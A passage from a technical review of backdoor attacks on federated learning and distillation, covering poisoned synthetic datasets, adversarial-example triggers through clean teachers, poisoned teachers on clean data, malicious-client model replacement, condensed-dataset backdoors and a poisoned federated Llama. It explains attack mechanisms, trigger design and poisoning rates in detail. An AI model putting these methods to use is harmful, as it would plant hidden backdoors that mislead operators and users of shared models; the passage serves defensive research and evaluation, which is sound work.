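Wu and colleagues also varied three settings of the loop, again with IID CIFAR-10 and few clients. One was the ratio of the clients' local training to the server's distillation, which is 1 by default. As they raised it from 0.5 to 2.5, the ASR fell slightly but stayed above 80%. A fall would be expected if clean training removes some of the backdoor and distillation restores it. But the range is fairly narrow, so the result is little evidence about a system in which clients do ten or twenty times as much training as the server.

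Changing the temperature between 0.5 and 10 made almost no difference to the ASR or clean accuracy. The formula accounts for this quite well, because the KL term divides the teachers' and student's logits by the same $\tau$. At any temperature, the term is therefore smallest when the student's lead equals the teachers' average lead. With the label term included, the illustration's best value for the student is 0.84 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.78 at 1 and 0.77 at 10.

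Wu and colleagues tried $\alpha$ values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the ASR fell from 85% to 65% when $\alpha$ rose beyond 0.6. This is puzzling because more weight on false labels ought to strengthen a backdoor, or at worst make no difference when the teachers already give the target class nearly all of the probability. The illustration also predicts a rise. At $\alpha = 0.8$, the student's best value would be 0.95 if six of the ten teachers had the backdoor, and 0.82 if none had.

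Wu and colleagues don't explain this, noting only that the attack remains effective at typical values. One possible explanation is that the illustration describes the student just after distillation, while the reported ASR is an average over the clients' models, which have since trained on clean data. A student that follows the synthetic labels closely will resemble the clients' previous models less, so the clients might change it more in the next round of local training and remove more of the backdoor. If so, ASR should rise with $\alpha$ when measured before local training but fall when measured afterwards. Until someone measures both, a defender should not count on a high $\alpha$ as protection.

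### Why a clean teacher is no safeguard

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the label weight directly outside federated learning, using one clean teacher, in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*. They began with an ordinary backdoor, using images with a white square and the attacker's label. In the notation above, they lowered $\alpha$ from 1 (labels only) to 0 (teacher only). Chen Wu also worked on the federated papers.

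With labels only, the student's ASR was close to 100% on CIFAR-10 and above 80% on CIFAR-100. With the teacher only, it was near zero on both. The clean teacher classifies images correctly despite the square, so a student that learns only from the teacher does too. The difference is in the direction the formula predicts, which suggests that the fall at high $\alpha$ in the federated system comes from the repeated rounds or from teachers that already have the backdoor. The result also supports the guess that a clean start and unlabelled distillation would defeat an ordinary trigger.

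But the paper's main result is a way around that protection. A clean teacher still makes mistakes, and an attacker can look for images that it misclassifies as the class the attacker wants. Ma and colleagues made small changes to many pixels in CIFAR-10 pictures of deer until the teacher classified them as frogs, although a person would still see deer. Such images are called adversarial examples. The researchers then added the white square and kept only the images that the teacher still classified as frogs.

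Each such image went into the distillation set with the label "frog". The teacher's prediction now matches the label, so both terms of the loss train the student to give the same answer. Because every altered image contains the square, the student can learn to associate it with frogs, even though the teacher has never responded to it. To test this, Ma and colleagues added only the square to ordinary deer pictures.

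The student then classified up to 100% of them as frogs, depending on how the researchers made the adversarial examples. Six of the eleven methods they tried led to an ASR of at least 92%, with or without labels in the loss. One of these, the widely used PGD, reached 99% in both cases. Students trained on clean data classified only 3% to 4% of the same pictures as frogs. The poisoned PGD students were also slightly more accurate on clean images (79% to 81%, against 74% to 77%), so a test of clean accuracy would not have revealed the attack.

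Other methods worked much less well. With the Carlini–Wagner attack, known for making very small changes, the ASR was 13% with labels and 6% without. Ma and colleagues suggest that the student sometimes learns the alteration instead of the square. The alteration is missing at test time, so a student that depends on it classifies the deer correctly. They also found that the backdoor transfers better when the teacher is confident in its mistake, because the student then gets a steadier signal to copy.

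The main experiments used a poisoning rate of 100% of the source class, which for CIFAR-10 means adding 5,000 altered deer images to 5,000 real frog images. In a separate test that replaced deer images instead of adding to them, a rate of 10% (500 images, or 1% of the whole training set) still gave an ASR of about 75%. A smaller student, with about a quarter of the teacher's parameters, still had an ASR of at least 99%.

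The evidence from larger photographs is less clear. The researchers used BigGAN to generate images part-way between a Chihuahua and an Egyptian cat, and kept those that the teacher classified as a cat. They report an ASR between 90% and 98% for three pairings of teacher and student, two of them with transformers as students. The backdoor doesn't account for all of this, since clean transformer students already classified 19% to 39% of the triggered Chihuahuas as cats. As the researchers describe the dataset, every training image labelled "Egyptian cat" also carried the white square.

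A second analysis in the same paper seems to contradict the ASR figures of 90% to 98%. When the researchers varied the label weight on this task, ASR was above 90% on the generated cat-like pictures with the square, but only 2% to 19% on ordinary Chihuahua photographs with the square. They attribute the low rates to the absence of such photographs from the distillation set. But the 90% to 98% figures supposedly also come from triggered Chihuahuas, so the same absence should have lowered them too. The CIFAR results are better evidence for the attack.

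These results come from a non-federated setup with one fixed teacher and one student, no averaging and no later training on clean data. The attacker also had to check every image against the teacher. In a federated system, the teachers are the clients' models, which change every round and do not yet exist when someone prepares the synthetic dataset. Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, so an attacker might use a stand-in model, but nobody has shown that this would work against an average of ten changing models.

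The method also requires an attacker who can edit or supply the finished images. Someone who can only tamper with an instruction can request a picture of a dog with a tennis ball, but can't use the instruction to compute the small pixel changes that make a particular classifier label a deer as a frog. The result shows that poisoned distillation images can still do harm when they have no labels and the models start out clean.

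### When the teacher is poisoned and the data are clean

Most research on backdoors and distillation assumes the opposite situation, in which the attacker publishes a poisoned teacher and the victim distils it on clean data. That research helps show how much the poisoned dataset contributes in the federated case.

In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models with four well-known backdoors on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, then distilled them into students using unaltered images. Each backdoor worked at least 96% of the time in the teacher but less than 1% of the time in the student. The unaltered images don't contain the trigger, so the student isn't trained on the teacher's response to it. De Muri and colleagues found that backdoors in language models also mostly fail to transfer when the trigger words are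 rare in the distillation data.

Lee and colleagues then built a backdoor that can pass from teacher to student through clean data. For the trigger, they searched the training images for a pattern that already occurred in some of them, such as a particular look of the bottom-right corner. They changed the labels of those images to the target class but didn't alter the pixels. The teacher learned to associate the pattern with the target class. Some of the student's clean images contained the same pattern, and the student learned the false association from the teacher's predictions on them. At test time, the attacker triggers the backdoor by pasting the pattern into any image. A second version used the broad distribution of light and colour across the whole image as the trigger.

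In *BackWeak*, Wang and Zhao (2025) first trained a normal teacher, then designed a faint trigger that hardly affects an untampered model, and fine-tuned the teacher on triggered images at a very low learning rate. They suppose that slow fine-tuning ties the backdoor to the features the teacher uses for ordinary images, so its predictions on clean images also shift slightly. The student then learns the backdoor from these shifts. The attacker and the victim used separate halves of the same dataset.

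| Backdoor in the teacher | Task | Teacher's ASR | Student's ASR after distillation on clean data |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| BadNets (white patch) | ImageNet | 99.11% | 0.11% |
| Blend (faint overlaid image) | ImageNet | 99.89% | 0.10% |
| WaNet (slight warping) | ImageNet | 99.98% | 0.09% |
| Refool (false reflection) | ImageNet | 97.73% | 0.80% |
| Lee and colleagues, corner pattern | ImageNet | 99.95% | 96.23% |
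| Lee and colleagues, whole-image pattern | ImageNet | 100% | 96.65% |
| Wang and Zhao | CIFAR-10 | 99.97% | 93.07% to 99.21% |
| Wang and Zhao | 50 ImageNet classes | 99.92% | 69.70% to 81.43% |

The ranges for Wang and Zhao cover three student architectures under ordinary distillation. One CIFAR-10 student reached only 60.77% with another method, which teaches the student how examples relate to one another.

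A student can learn about a trigger from images that do not contain it. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* describes a harmless precedent, in which the researchers removed every 3 from the handwritten digits used for distillation. The student still recognised about 87% of the 3s in the test set, and 98.6% after they adjusted a single number that had made it answer "3" too rarely. The teacher's probabilities for other digits, such as a 2 that looks a little like a 3, had given the student enough information to recognise 3s.

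Wang and Zhao also question some earlier attacks on distillation. One of them, ADBA, used triggers so disruptive that CIFAR-10 models without any backdoor already chose the target class for 85% to 97% of triggered images. Most of the reported success therefore had little to do with a backdoor passing from teacher to student. On the 50 ImageNet classes, ADBA's triggers had almost no effect on clean models, but the poisoned teacher classified only 27% of clean images correctly, compared with 74% for an unpoisoned teacher. Wang and Zhao's own triggers had an ASR of only 2% to 6% on clean models.

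In the most useful of these experiments for a federated system, Lee and colleagues kept the same poisoned teacher and changed only the distillation data. The student's ASR stayed between 95% and 100% with everyday photographs from another collection or with computer-generated images, even though the student trained on computer-generated images classified only about 15% of clean images correctly. With photographs from 50 of the ImageNet classes, the ASR was at least 94% if the target class was among them and zero if it was not.

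A synthetic dataset can be free of triggers and still pass on a backdoor if the teacher's trigger is a pattern that the synthetic images happen to contain. The attacker would have to control a teacher model, for instance a ready-made model that the server downloaded as a starting point. An attacker who can poison the synthetic dataset doesn't need to choose the trigger so carefully, because the triggered images are then part of the distillation data. Even a plain white square is enough, although the backdoor using that trigger almost disappeared in Lee and colleagues' students.

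The student's starting point should make clean distillation less effective at removing a backdoor in a federated system than in these tests. Lee and colleagues trained a separate student network, which could acquire the backdoor only through the teacher's predictions. In FedDF, the student begins as the average of the clients' models, so it inherits any backdoor in their parameters before distillation starts.

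## How does the attack compare with attacks by malicious clients?

In the older kind of federated backdoor, the attacker controls one or more clients and sends the server poisoned updates. Xi Li and colleagues compared such an attack with their own in all three papers. The synthetic-data backdoor was far stronger on images, but the malicious client sometimes did as well or better on text. Other groups have since shown that a more skilful client attacker can succeed on images too.

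### How one client plants a backdoor

The attacker adds the trigger to some of the client's private examples, gives them the target label, trains the model as usual and uploads the result. The server then averages this model with the honest clients' models, which reduces the attacker's change to a tenth if ten clients of equal size take part.

The attacker can make up for this by enlarging the change before uploading it. Let $w_t$ be the shared model at the start of the round and $x$ a model with the backdoor. If client $a$ uploads $w_t + \gamma(x - w_t)$ and every other client $k$ changes its model by $d_k$, the average is

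$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \gamma\,\frac{n_a}{n}\,(x - w_t) + \sum_{k \neq a} \frac{n_k}{n}\, d_k$$

With $\gamma = n/n_a$, the first two terms add up to $x$. The new shared model is then the attacker's model plus the honest clients' changes, which are small once training has nearly converged. This technique is called model replacement. With ten equal clients, $\gamma$ is 10, which makes the upload conspicuous. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also found in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* that scaling can noticeably lower clean accuracy, and they argue that an attacker who wants to stay hidden should avoid it.

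A malicious client can act only in rounds when the server selects it. If the server picks 10 of 100 clients at random each round, one compromised client takes part in about five of 50 rounds. In the other 45 or so, honest clients train on clean data and may gradually erase the backdoor. In a cross-silo system, the same client takes part in all 50 rounds.

A malicious client has much worse odds in a real fleet of phones. If a server picks 1,000 of a million phones per round, a given phone has about a 5% chance of taking part even once in 50 rounds, and its update makes up a thousandth of the average in any round it joins. A poisoned starting model reaches every phone that takes part, however many there are.

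Chen and colleagues give another example of how client selection limits attackers. If 10 of 100 clients are chosen per round, an attacker must control at least 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four compromised clients into a given round. Few attackers could control that many, but not every attack needs four compromised clients in the same round.

### The three comparisons

Each paper compared a system without an attack, one with a single malicious client, and one with a poisoned synthetic dataset. All ran for 50 rounds with DistilBERT or ResNet-18 and 10,000 synthetic examples, at a poisoning rate of 20%.

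In the workshop paper, Li and colleagues used 100 clients with 15 chosen per round, or 10 clients that always took part. The malicious client did not enlarge its updates. The PAKDD paper used 50 clients with five chosen per round, or five that always took part. In the IJCNN paper, Li and colleagues used 100 clients with 10 chosen per round, or 10 that always took part, and amplified the attacker's updates by 300%. For CIFAR-100 they used only 20 or five clients, so that each had enough data.

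The table shows ASR. The image results come from the IJCNN paper and the text results from the workshop paper, except for the last two rows, which come from the PAKDD paper and involve clients with different architectures.

| Task | Client data | Setting | No attack | Malicious client | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | IID | Cross-device | 3.87% | 3.96% | 96.36% |
| CIFAR-10 | IID | Cross-silo | 1.96% | 40.58% | 93.83% |
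| CIFAR-10 | Non-IID | Cross-device | 7.63% | 8.08% | 93.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | Non-IID | Cross-silo | 11.25% | 29.44% | 92.13% |
| CIFAR-100 | IID | Cross-device | 0.52% | 7.28% | 89.58% |
| CIFAR-100 | IID | Cross-silo | 0.33% | 63.87% | 87.31% |
| SST-2 | IID | Cross-device | 22.29% | 65.76% | 99.77% |
| SST-2 | IID | Cross-silo | 42.11% | 100.00% | 99.77% |
| AG-News | IID | Cross-device | 1.15% | 7.53% | 93.76% |
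| AG-News | IID | Cross-silo | 0.73% | 98.92% | 95.57% |
| SST-2, mixed architectures | Non-IID | Cross-silo | 6.04% | 74.10% | 63.92% |
| AG-News, mixed architectures | Non-IID | Cross-silo | 2.05% | 41.85% | 19.82% |

On images, the synthetic-data backdoor outperformed the malicious-client attack in every comparison. In the cross-device CIFAR-10 tests, the malicious client's attack success rate (ASR) was within half a percentage point of the rate without an attack. Li and colleagues attribute this to the client rarely being selected for training, and its much higher ASR in the cross-silo tests supports this explanation.

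Clean accuracy would not have revealed the synthetic-data attack. On IID CIFAR-10 in the cross-silo setting, it was 81.66% with the attack and 81.60% without. In the cross-device setting, it was 63.92% with the attack and 66.28% without. An operator with no clean system for comparison could easily miss that drop.

The malicious client's attack was also less effective when clients used different model architectures. On IID CIFAR-100 in the cross-silo setting, its ASR fell from 63.87% to 29.29%, while the synthetic-data backdoor's ASR rose slightly, from 87.31% to 88.13%. The server averages parameters only among clients with the same architecture, so the attacker's update can influence the other models only through distillation, whereas a poisoned synthetic dataset affects models of every architecture directly.

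### Where the malicious client did better

On text in the cross-silo setting, an attack by one malicious client out of ten reached an ASR of 100% on SST-2. On IID AG-News data, its ASR was about three points higher than that of the synthetic-data backdoor. Li and colleagues describe the two attacks as comparable in this setting, which seems right. An attacker who already controls one of ten organisations would gain little from also tampering with the generator.

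The PAKDD results are less consistent. With mixed architectures and non-IID AG-News data, the malicious client's attack had more than twice the ASR of the synthetic-data backdoor. With identical architectures, the synthetic-data backdoor had the higher ASR on non-IID data (75.82% against 48.54%), while the malicious client's attack had the higher ASR on IID data (78.83% against 49.91%).

No obvious mechanism explains this pattern. Li and colleagues give one figure per test, without the spread over repeated runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Across the cross-silo tests in the workshop and PAKDD papers, the synthetic-data ASR on AG-News ranges from 19.82% to 98.98% with the same trigger sentence and nominal poisoning rate. The attack on news items is therefore much less predictable than the best results suggest.

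Models without a backdoor already have a high ASR on SST-2, so the SST-2 figures also need correcting for this baseline. In the IID cross-device test, the malicious client raised the ASR above the baseline by 43 percentage points, and the synthetic data raised it by 77. In the cross-silo test, both raised it by about 58 points.

Ordinary mistakes can't fully account for a baseline of 42%. That model classified 90.71% of clean reviews correctly, and about half the test reviews are positive. Even if all its mistakes had been on positive reviews, it would have misclassified fewer than 20% of them. The token "cf" probably pushes some reviews towards "negative" by itself, perhaps because it makes the text look garbled. An attack looks stronger than it is when its trigger already favours the target class.

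### Was the malicious client a fair opponent?

The malicious-client attack in the PAKDD paper had a probably unintended handicap. In FedMD, clients exchange only predictions on public examples, so a malicious client can pass on its response to the trigger only if some of those examples contain the trigger. Li and colleagues therefore added triggered examples with correct labels to the public dataset, which they describe as strengthening the attack.

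But every client first trains on the public dataset, so the honest models learned from the correct labels to ignore the trigger. The cross-device results suggest this, because on IID SST-2 with identical architectures, the ASR was 38.24% without an attack and 0.22% with the malicious client. An attack that was merely too weak would have left the rate near 38%. These tests therefore do not reliably estimate what a malicious client can do when the server selects it rarely.

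The IJCNN paper may have the same problem. Li and colleagues again added triggered data to the server's distillation set to help the malicious client, but they don't state how they labeled it. Correct labels seem more likely, because the result would be surprisingly weak with the attacker's labels. In their ablation, poisoned distillation data alone brought the ASR above 80% within about 40 rounds in the cross-silo setting. If the labels were correct, the label term in the server's loss worked against the backdoor in every round, and the 40.58% may understate what one amplified client can achieve.

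A single malicious client also has little influence. Bi and Li (2024), in *Securing Federated Learning against Backdoor Threats with Foundation Model Integration*, needed a strong client attack to test a defence, so they compromised two of ten clients and adjusted the attack's settings. On IID CIFAR-10, this attack had an ASR of 96.50%, slightly higher than the 92.67% they measured for the synthetic-data backdoor in the same setting. On non-IID data, its ASR was 60.38%, compared with 90.43% for the synthetic-data backdoor. The two-client attack reached 92.36% on non-IID data when the trigger was a faint overlaid image instead of the white square.

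In a cross-silo system, the attack's large advantage on CIFAR-10 therefore depends on which malicious-client attack it is compared with. Two malicious clients out of ten can do about as well as a poisoned dataset, at least with IID data. The comparison doesn't show whether two hospitals would collude or whether an intruder could take over both. Xi Li co-wrote both papers, so the later result comes from the same laboratory as the weaker baseline.

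Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, document the same kind of problem in related research. Many papers claim that a backdoor becomes stronger when several clients each train on one piece of the trigger. Their evidence came from comparing several attackers who split the trigger with one attacker who used all of it. In 875 paired runs, Lian and colleagues separated the effect of adding attackers from the effect of splitting the trigger. Adding attackers who all used the full trigger raised the ASR in every set-up they measured, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers had a much smaller effect, and in some layouts it brought no gain.

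The two attacks in the IJCNN paper are just as unequal in the amount of training on the trigger. The server trained on 1,800 triggered CIFAR-10 images for 150 passes before the first round and five more in each of 50 rounds, so it trained on a triggered image 720,000 times. The paper does not give the malicious client's poisoning rate, but at the PAKDD paper's rate of 20%, the client would have had about 1,000 triggered images in the cross-silo test and 100 in the cross-device test. With five passes in each round it joined, it would have trained on a triggered image about 250,000 times in the cross-silo test and 2,500 times in the cross-device test, and averaging would then have diluted the effect.

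This inequality is part of the attack, since someone who poisons the dataset gets the server to do all that training. But it means the comparison can't show whether a backdoor spreads better from the server than from a client when the amount of poison is the same. For an operator deciding what to protect first, it is more useful to compare what each attacker needs. Someone poisoning the synthetic data needs access to the generator's instructions or output, while someone attacking through clients needs to control enough of them.

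### What stronger client attacks achieve

More recent client attacks have succeeded despite rare selection in simulations of the same size. In *DOPA*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2025) assumed one compromised client among 100, with 10 chosen at random per round and 50 rounds in which to attack. The attacker could therefore expect to take part about five times, as in the IJCNN paper's cross-device tests. Both papers used ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10.

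The attacks differ in the trigger. The attacker makes several copies of the shared model and trains each a little differently, to imitate honest clients with different data. The attacker then searches for a trigger pattern that fools all the copies. Whenever the server selects the client, the client trains on images with this pattern and the target label.

| Attack by one client of 100 | Aggregation | ASR, mildly non-IID | ASR, strongly non-IID |
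|---|---|---:|---:|
| Neurotoxin | FedAvg | 0.76% | 1.05% |
| A3FL | FedAvg | 99.20% | 17.02% |
| DOPA | FedAvg | 100% | 99.99% |
| DOPA | FedDF | 99.51% | 95.34% |

Neurotoxin tries to make the backdoor last by changing mainly the parameters that honest clients barely change. Its near-zero result agrees with the failure of the malicious client in the IJCNN paper, so Li and colleagues were probably right that a conventional attack by one rarely selected client does not work. A3FL and DOPA both optimise the trigger. DOPA succeeded even with FedDF, the distillation method the IJCNN system builds on, and left clean accuracy almost unchanged.

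A malicious client has an advantage over someone who poisons the dataset in advance, because the client receives the current shared model in every round it joins and can fit the trigger to that model. However, the attacker needs to control a client that the server will select. Controlling one client in 100 is plausible in a small consortium, but in a fleet of a million phones it would mean controlling 10,000.

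An optimised trigger also makes the ASR harder to interpret. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran many attacks and defences under uniform conditions in their *BackFed* benchmark, and found that such triggers could reach an ASR of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before any client had poisoned the model. The search had found a pattern that the clean model already mistook for the target class, so part of the final ASR reflects a weakness the model had from the start. Qin and colleagues do not report the ASR of DOPA's trigger on a clean model in their main results. The white square in Li and colleagues' tests had an ASR of only 2% to 11% on CIFAR-10 models without a backdoor.

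In BackFed's main tests, the attacker controlled 10 of the 100 clients, and the server selected 10 clients at random in each of 300 rounds. With FedAvg on CIFAR-10, the average ASR over the last 30 rounds was 58.2% for a fixed pattern, 96.9% for A3FL and 100% for IBA, another attack with an optimised trigger. The fixed pattern is the closest match to the white square. On average, one malicious client took part in each round, as in the IJCNN paper's cross-silo tests. Those tests reached an ASR of 29% to 41% on CIFAR-10 in 50 rounds, so BackFed's 58% after 300 rounds is broadly in line with them.

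Dao and colleagues also tested model replacement, with all the malicious clients sending enlarged updates in a single round. The ASR with a fixed pattern was 99.4%. An attacker can therefore succeed quickly with conspicuous updates if the server does not check them.

Published results for client attacks are not always reliable. Dao and colleagues found that the official code for A3FL let the trigger take pixel values that no real image can have, and the attack became much weaker when they corrected this. Chen and colleagues re-tested six backdoor attacks on image, text and tabular data. They used random client selection and no scaling, with 1% to 10% of clients compromised. Several attacks that had looked consistently strong became less effective or lowered clean accuracy, and the results varied considerably between datasets.

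Chen and colleagues also recommend averaging the ASR over the last tenth of the rounds, because it can fluctuate between rounds. No one has yet independently re-tested the synthetic-data backdoor in this way. Random client selection would probably affect it less, since it does not depend on which clients take part, but the amount of clean local training could still make a large difference.

### How the poisoning rate changes the result

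Two of the papers varied the share of triggered images, both on IID CIFAR-10 in the cross-silo setting. In the PAKDD paper, Li and colleagues tested five shares from 5% to 25% with mixed architectures. The ASR was already about 75% at 5% and rose with the share. In the IJCNN paper, Li and colleagues tested shares from 1% to 20% with identical architectures and report an ASR above 80% once the share exceeded 10%. Clean accuracy barely changed in either test.

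The two results are compatible, since 75% at a rate of 5% is below 80%. They suggest that an attacker could use a quarter of the usual amount of poisoned data and lose perhaps 15 to 20 percentage points of ASR.

The IJCNN paper's description implies that the attack was less effective at 1%, the rate most likely to escape a quick inspection, but doesn't state by how much. Neither paper varied the rate for text, non-IID data or cross-device training. Mislabelled pictures would also be harder to hide in a task with many classes. On CIFAR-100, even a rate of 1% would add 99 mislabelled pictures to the 100 genuine ones in the target class.

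### Limits of the experiments

All these comparisons used small classifiers. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters and DistilBERT about 66 million, while many current federated projects fine-tune language models with billions of parameters. *When the Aggregator Cheats* offers some evidence on a larger model, but its attacker is a dishonest server that poisons the finished model just before release.

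In one test in *When the Aggregator Cheats*, the server fine-tuned a federated Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 200 question-and-answer pairs written by another language model. A tenth of the pairs contained the trigger. The ASR was 93%, but the quality of answers to ordinary questions fell from 7.69 to 4.67 out of 10. Poisoned pairs made from the clients' own data gave an ASR of 95% and a quality score of 7.47. The damage therefore seems to come more from the mismatch between the generated text and the real task than from the trigger. If clients then trained on their private data, as they do after synthetic pre-training, they might repair the damage and also weaken the backdoor.

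The simulations were small in other ways. Li and colleagues argue that their attack would work with millions of clients, and the mechanism gives good reason to expect this, but their largest test had 100 clients. Real systems may also use far more than 10,000 synthetic examples. Nobody has tested whether the attack would need the same share of poisoned examples in a larger dataset or only a similar number.

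The evidence for the synthetic-data backdoor in federated learning also comes from one group of collaborators. On IID CIFAR-10, Bi and Li measured an ASR of 92.67% in the cross-silo setting and 96.31% in the cross-device setting, close to the figures in the IJCNN paper. But many of their figures for existing defences match that paper's to two decimal places, so the two papers evidently share experimental runs and are not independent replications.

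There is no publicly documented case of this attack on a deployed federated system. That is only weak evidence that these systems are safe, because operators would have little reason to look for a backdoor in a model that seems to behave normally.

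## Do datasets condensed from real data carry the same risk?

A party in a federated system can also make a synthetic dataset by compressing its own real data into a few artificial examples. This is called dataset condensation or dataset distillation, and it is different from knowledge distillation. Condensed datasets can carry backdoors with success rates near 100%, but the attacker has to hold the real data, run the condensation or handle the finished set. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which one victim trained one model, without federated clients.

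### Compressing 50,000 images into 100

Condensation optimises the pixels of a small set of synthetic images. The goal is for a model trained on them to classify new images about as well as one trained on the full dataset. An early method reduced the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 to 100, ten for each class. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) report in *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* that a model trained on those 100 images classified 64.6% of test images correctly, compared with 84.8% for a model trained on all 50,000.

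A common method is gradient matching. Arazzi, Cihangiroglu and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Federated Dataset Distillation*, use a version that minimises

$$\sum_{c=1}^{C} \big\lVert \nabla_\theta\, \ell(S_c;\theta) - \nabla_\theta\, \ell(T_c;\theta) \big\rVert_2$$

Here $T_c$ is a batch of real examples of class $c$, $S_c$ is the synthetic examples of that class, and $\ell$ is the average loss of a model with parameters $\theta$. The two gradients describe how each set of examples would change the model in one training step. If they match throughout training, both sets lead to similar models. The algorithm therefore adjusts the synthetic pixels to bring the gradients closer, trains the model a little further and repeats the process. An alternative called distribution matching compares the average features that randomly initialised networks compute for real and synthetic images.

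Federated systems exchange condensed sets mainly to save bandwidth. A hundred CIFAR-10 images contain 307,200 pixel values, far fewer than the 11 million parameters of ResNet-18. In several systems that Arazzi and colleagues survey, including FedD3 and FedDM, each client condenses its own data and uploads the result. Hospitals could share a few synthetic scans this way instead of thousands of large files. Arazzi and colleagues object that this weakens privacy because a condensed image may still reflect features of an identifiable patient.

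### Poisoning the data during condensation

Liu and colleagues published the first attacks on dataset condensation. Their attacker is a company that offers condensation as a service. A customer either sends the company a dataset to compress or buys a ready-made condensed set, then trains a model without the company's involvement.

Ordinary poisoning works badly on such a small set. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a set of 100 images contains one triggered image. When Liu and colleagues tried this, the attack success rate (ASR) was only 15.2%. A person could also easily check all 100 images.

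They therefore put the trigger into the real images before condensing them. The gradient for a class is an average over its examples. If a share $q$ of the images with the target label contain the trigger, the synthetic images for that class have to match

$$(1-q)\, g_{\text{clean}} + q\, g_{\text{trig}}$$

where $g_{\text{clean}}$ and $g_{\text{trig}}$ are the average gradients for the clean and triggered images. Suppose the attacker picks 1% of CIFAR-10 at random, adds the trigger and gives those 500 images the target label. About 9% of the images with that label then contain the trigger. Condensation can spread its influence across all the synthetic images for the class, so none of them has to be an obvious poisoned example.

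The attack was unreliable when the trigger was a fixed white square. The attack success rate (ASR) reached 69.2% in one CIFAR-10 test and 71.2% in a test on photographs of house numbers, but the attack failed in other tests. On CIFAR-100, the ASR never exceeded 12.8%. Liu and colleagues suggest that condensation loses part of the trigger when it compresses the data.

Their stronger attack, Doorping, updates the trigger during condensation. In each round, the attacker adjusts the trigger to strongly activate an influential neuron in the current model, adds it to 1% of the real images, and then updates the synthetic images. The ASR was above 95% in almost all of their main tests, and the two lowest results were 81.1% and 69.3%. In one CIFAR-10 test, the ASR was 100%. Clean accuracy in that test was 63.5%, compared with 64.9% for a model trained on an untampered condensed set.

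*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks on Dataset Distillation* (2024) notes that condensation can counteract backdoors already in the original data, but shows that triggers designed to survive it can be effective. The danger is therefore greatest when the attacker controls the condensation, and smaller when an honest party condenses data that someone else has poisoned with an ordinary trigger. *Backdoor Attack Against Dataset Distillation in Natural Language Processing* (2024) extends these attacks from images to condensed text.

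### Making the poison harder to see

Liu and colleagues write that people cannot recognise Doorping's trigger in the condensed images. Yang, Lv and colleagues (2026) disagree in *InkDrop*, where they show condensed images in which earlier attacks left unnatural patterns, and test images on which the trigger is plainly visible. Visible traces are a serious weakness when the whole dataset is small enough to inspect by hand.

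The same group designed two attacks to avoid such traces. In both, the malicious party is a data owner who condenses its own data for a partner that cannot receive the full dataset. Yang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *SNEAKDOOR*, target distribution matching in three stages:

1. The attacker condenses the clean data, trains a trial model on the result, and finds the two classes that the model confuses most often. One becomes the source class and the other the target class.
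2. A second network learns to alter each source-class image slightly so that the model classifies it as the target class. The alteration differs from image to image.
3. The attacker adds altered source images, with the target label, to the real images of the target class and condenses that class again.

SNEAKDOOR's ASR ranged from 97.3% to 100% across five datasets and four condensation methods, with 50 synthetic images per class. Doorping was much less consistent in the same tests. On STL-10, another collection of photographs in ten classes, its ASR was 100% with one condensation method but between 14.9% and 31.4% with the other three.

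SNEAKDOOR's triggers were also less visible. On a structural similarity scale where 1 means two images are identical, altered CIFAR-10 images scored 0.66 against their originals, compared with 0.08 when the researchers used a fixed pattern. InkDrop also aims to make triggers less visible, by choosing source images that are already ambiguous to the model and penalising changes that a viewer would notice.

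SNEAKDOOR's high ASR is not directly comparable with Doorping's, because SNEAKDOOR's trigger is made for images of one source class, while Doorping's is meant to work on any image. SNEAKDOOR's trigger is designed to fool a trial model, so it might also fool a model without a backdoor, and the main comparison does not give the ASR for models trained on clean condensed sets. The attack also needs a fairly high poisoning rate, which its designers list as a limitation.

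The backdoor did not always transfer to a different architecture. With a CIFAR-10 set made by gradient matching, the ASR was 86.5% on one network, 53.4% on ResNet-18 and 0% on a version of AlexNet. The researchers attribute such failures to the poor quality of the sets this method produces. With the other three methods, the ASR was at least 90% in 21 of 27 tests on different architectures.

### Altering a finished set

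*Dark Distillation* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) argues that owners are unlikely to poison their own data. The paper's attacker is a third party who intercepts a clean condensed set, alters it and passes it on. The attacker has no access to the real data and does not know which condensation method the owner used.

The attacker first trains a model on the intercepted set, then makes stand-ins for the missing real images by changing random noise until the model assigns it to a given class. These stand-ins look nothing like photographs, but they produce similar features inside the network. The attacker adds the trigger to them and alters the condensed images so that a model trained on the altered set will assign the triggered stand-ins to the target class. The attacker also tries to keep the set's gradients close to those of the original so that ordinary performance suffers little.

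In the AAAI 2026 version of Yang, Yan and colleagues' *Poisoned Distillation*, attacking a CIFAR-10 set with one image per class took 41.5 seconds on a single graphics card. The results below are for models with the same architecture as the attacker's.

| Condensed dataset | Images per class | Clean accuracy, original set | Clean accuracy, altered set | ASR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, gradient matching | 1 | 27.77% | 25.79% | 100.00% |
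| CIFAR-10, gradient matching | 10 | 42.63% | 35.92% | 100.00% |
| CIFAR-10, distribution matching | 50 | 54.19% | 35.26% | 99.25% |
| CIFAR-100, gradient matching | 1 | 10.77% | 9.97% | 99.83% |
| CIFAR-100, gradient matching with image augmentation | 10 | 23.28% | 8.35% | 41.90% |

The attack lowered clean accuracy by 19 percentage points for the 50-image set and by nearly two-thirds for the larger CIFAR-100 set. A recipient who knew what accuracy to expect would notice such losses, so in these tests the sets that were most useful for training were also the hardest to poison discreetly. The researchers call the loss of accuracy acceptable, which is fair only for the smallest sets.

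Results also varied when the victim used another architecture. For AlexNet and the CIFAR-10 set with ten images per class, ASR averaged 41.41% over ten runs with a standard deviation of 41.24 points, so the attack probably worked well in some runs and hardly at all in others.

A digital signature from the owner would let recipients detect changes made in transit, but not poisoning by the owner or a condensation service before the dataset was signed.

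### Why many contributors help, and when they don't

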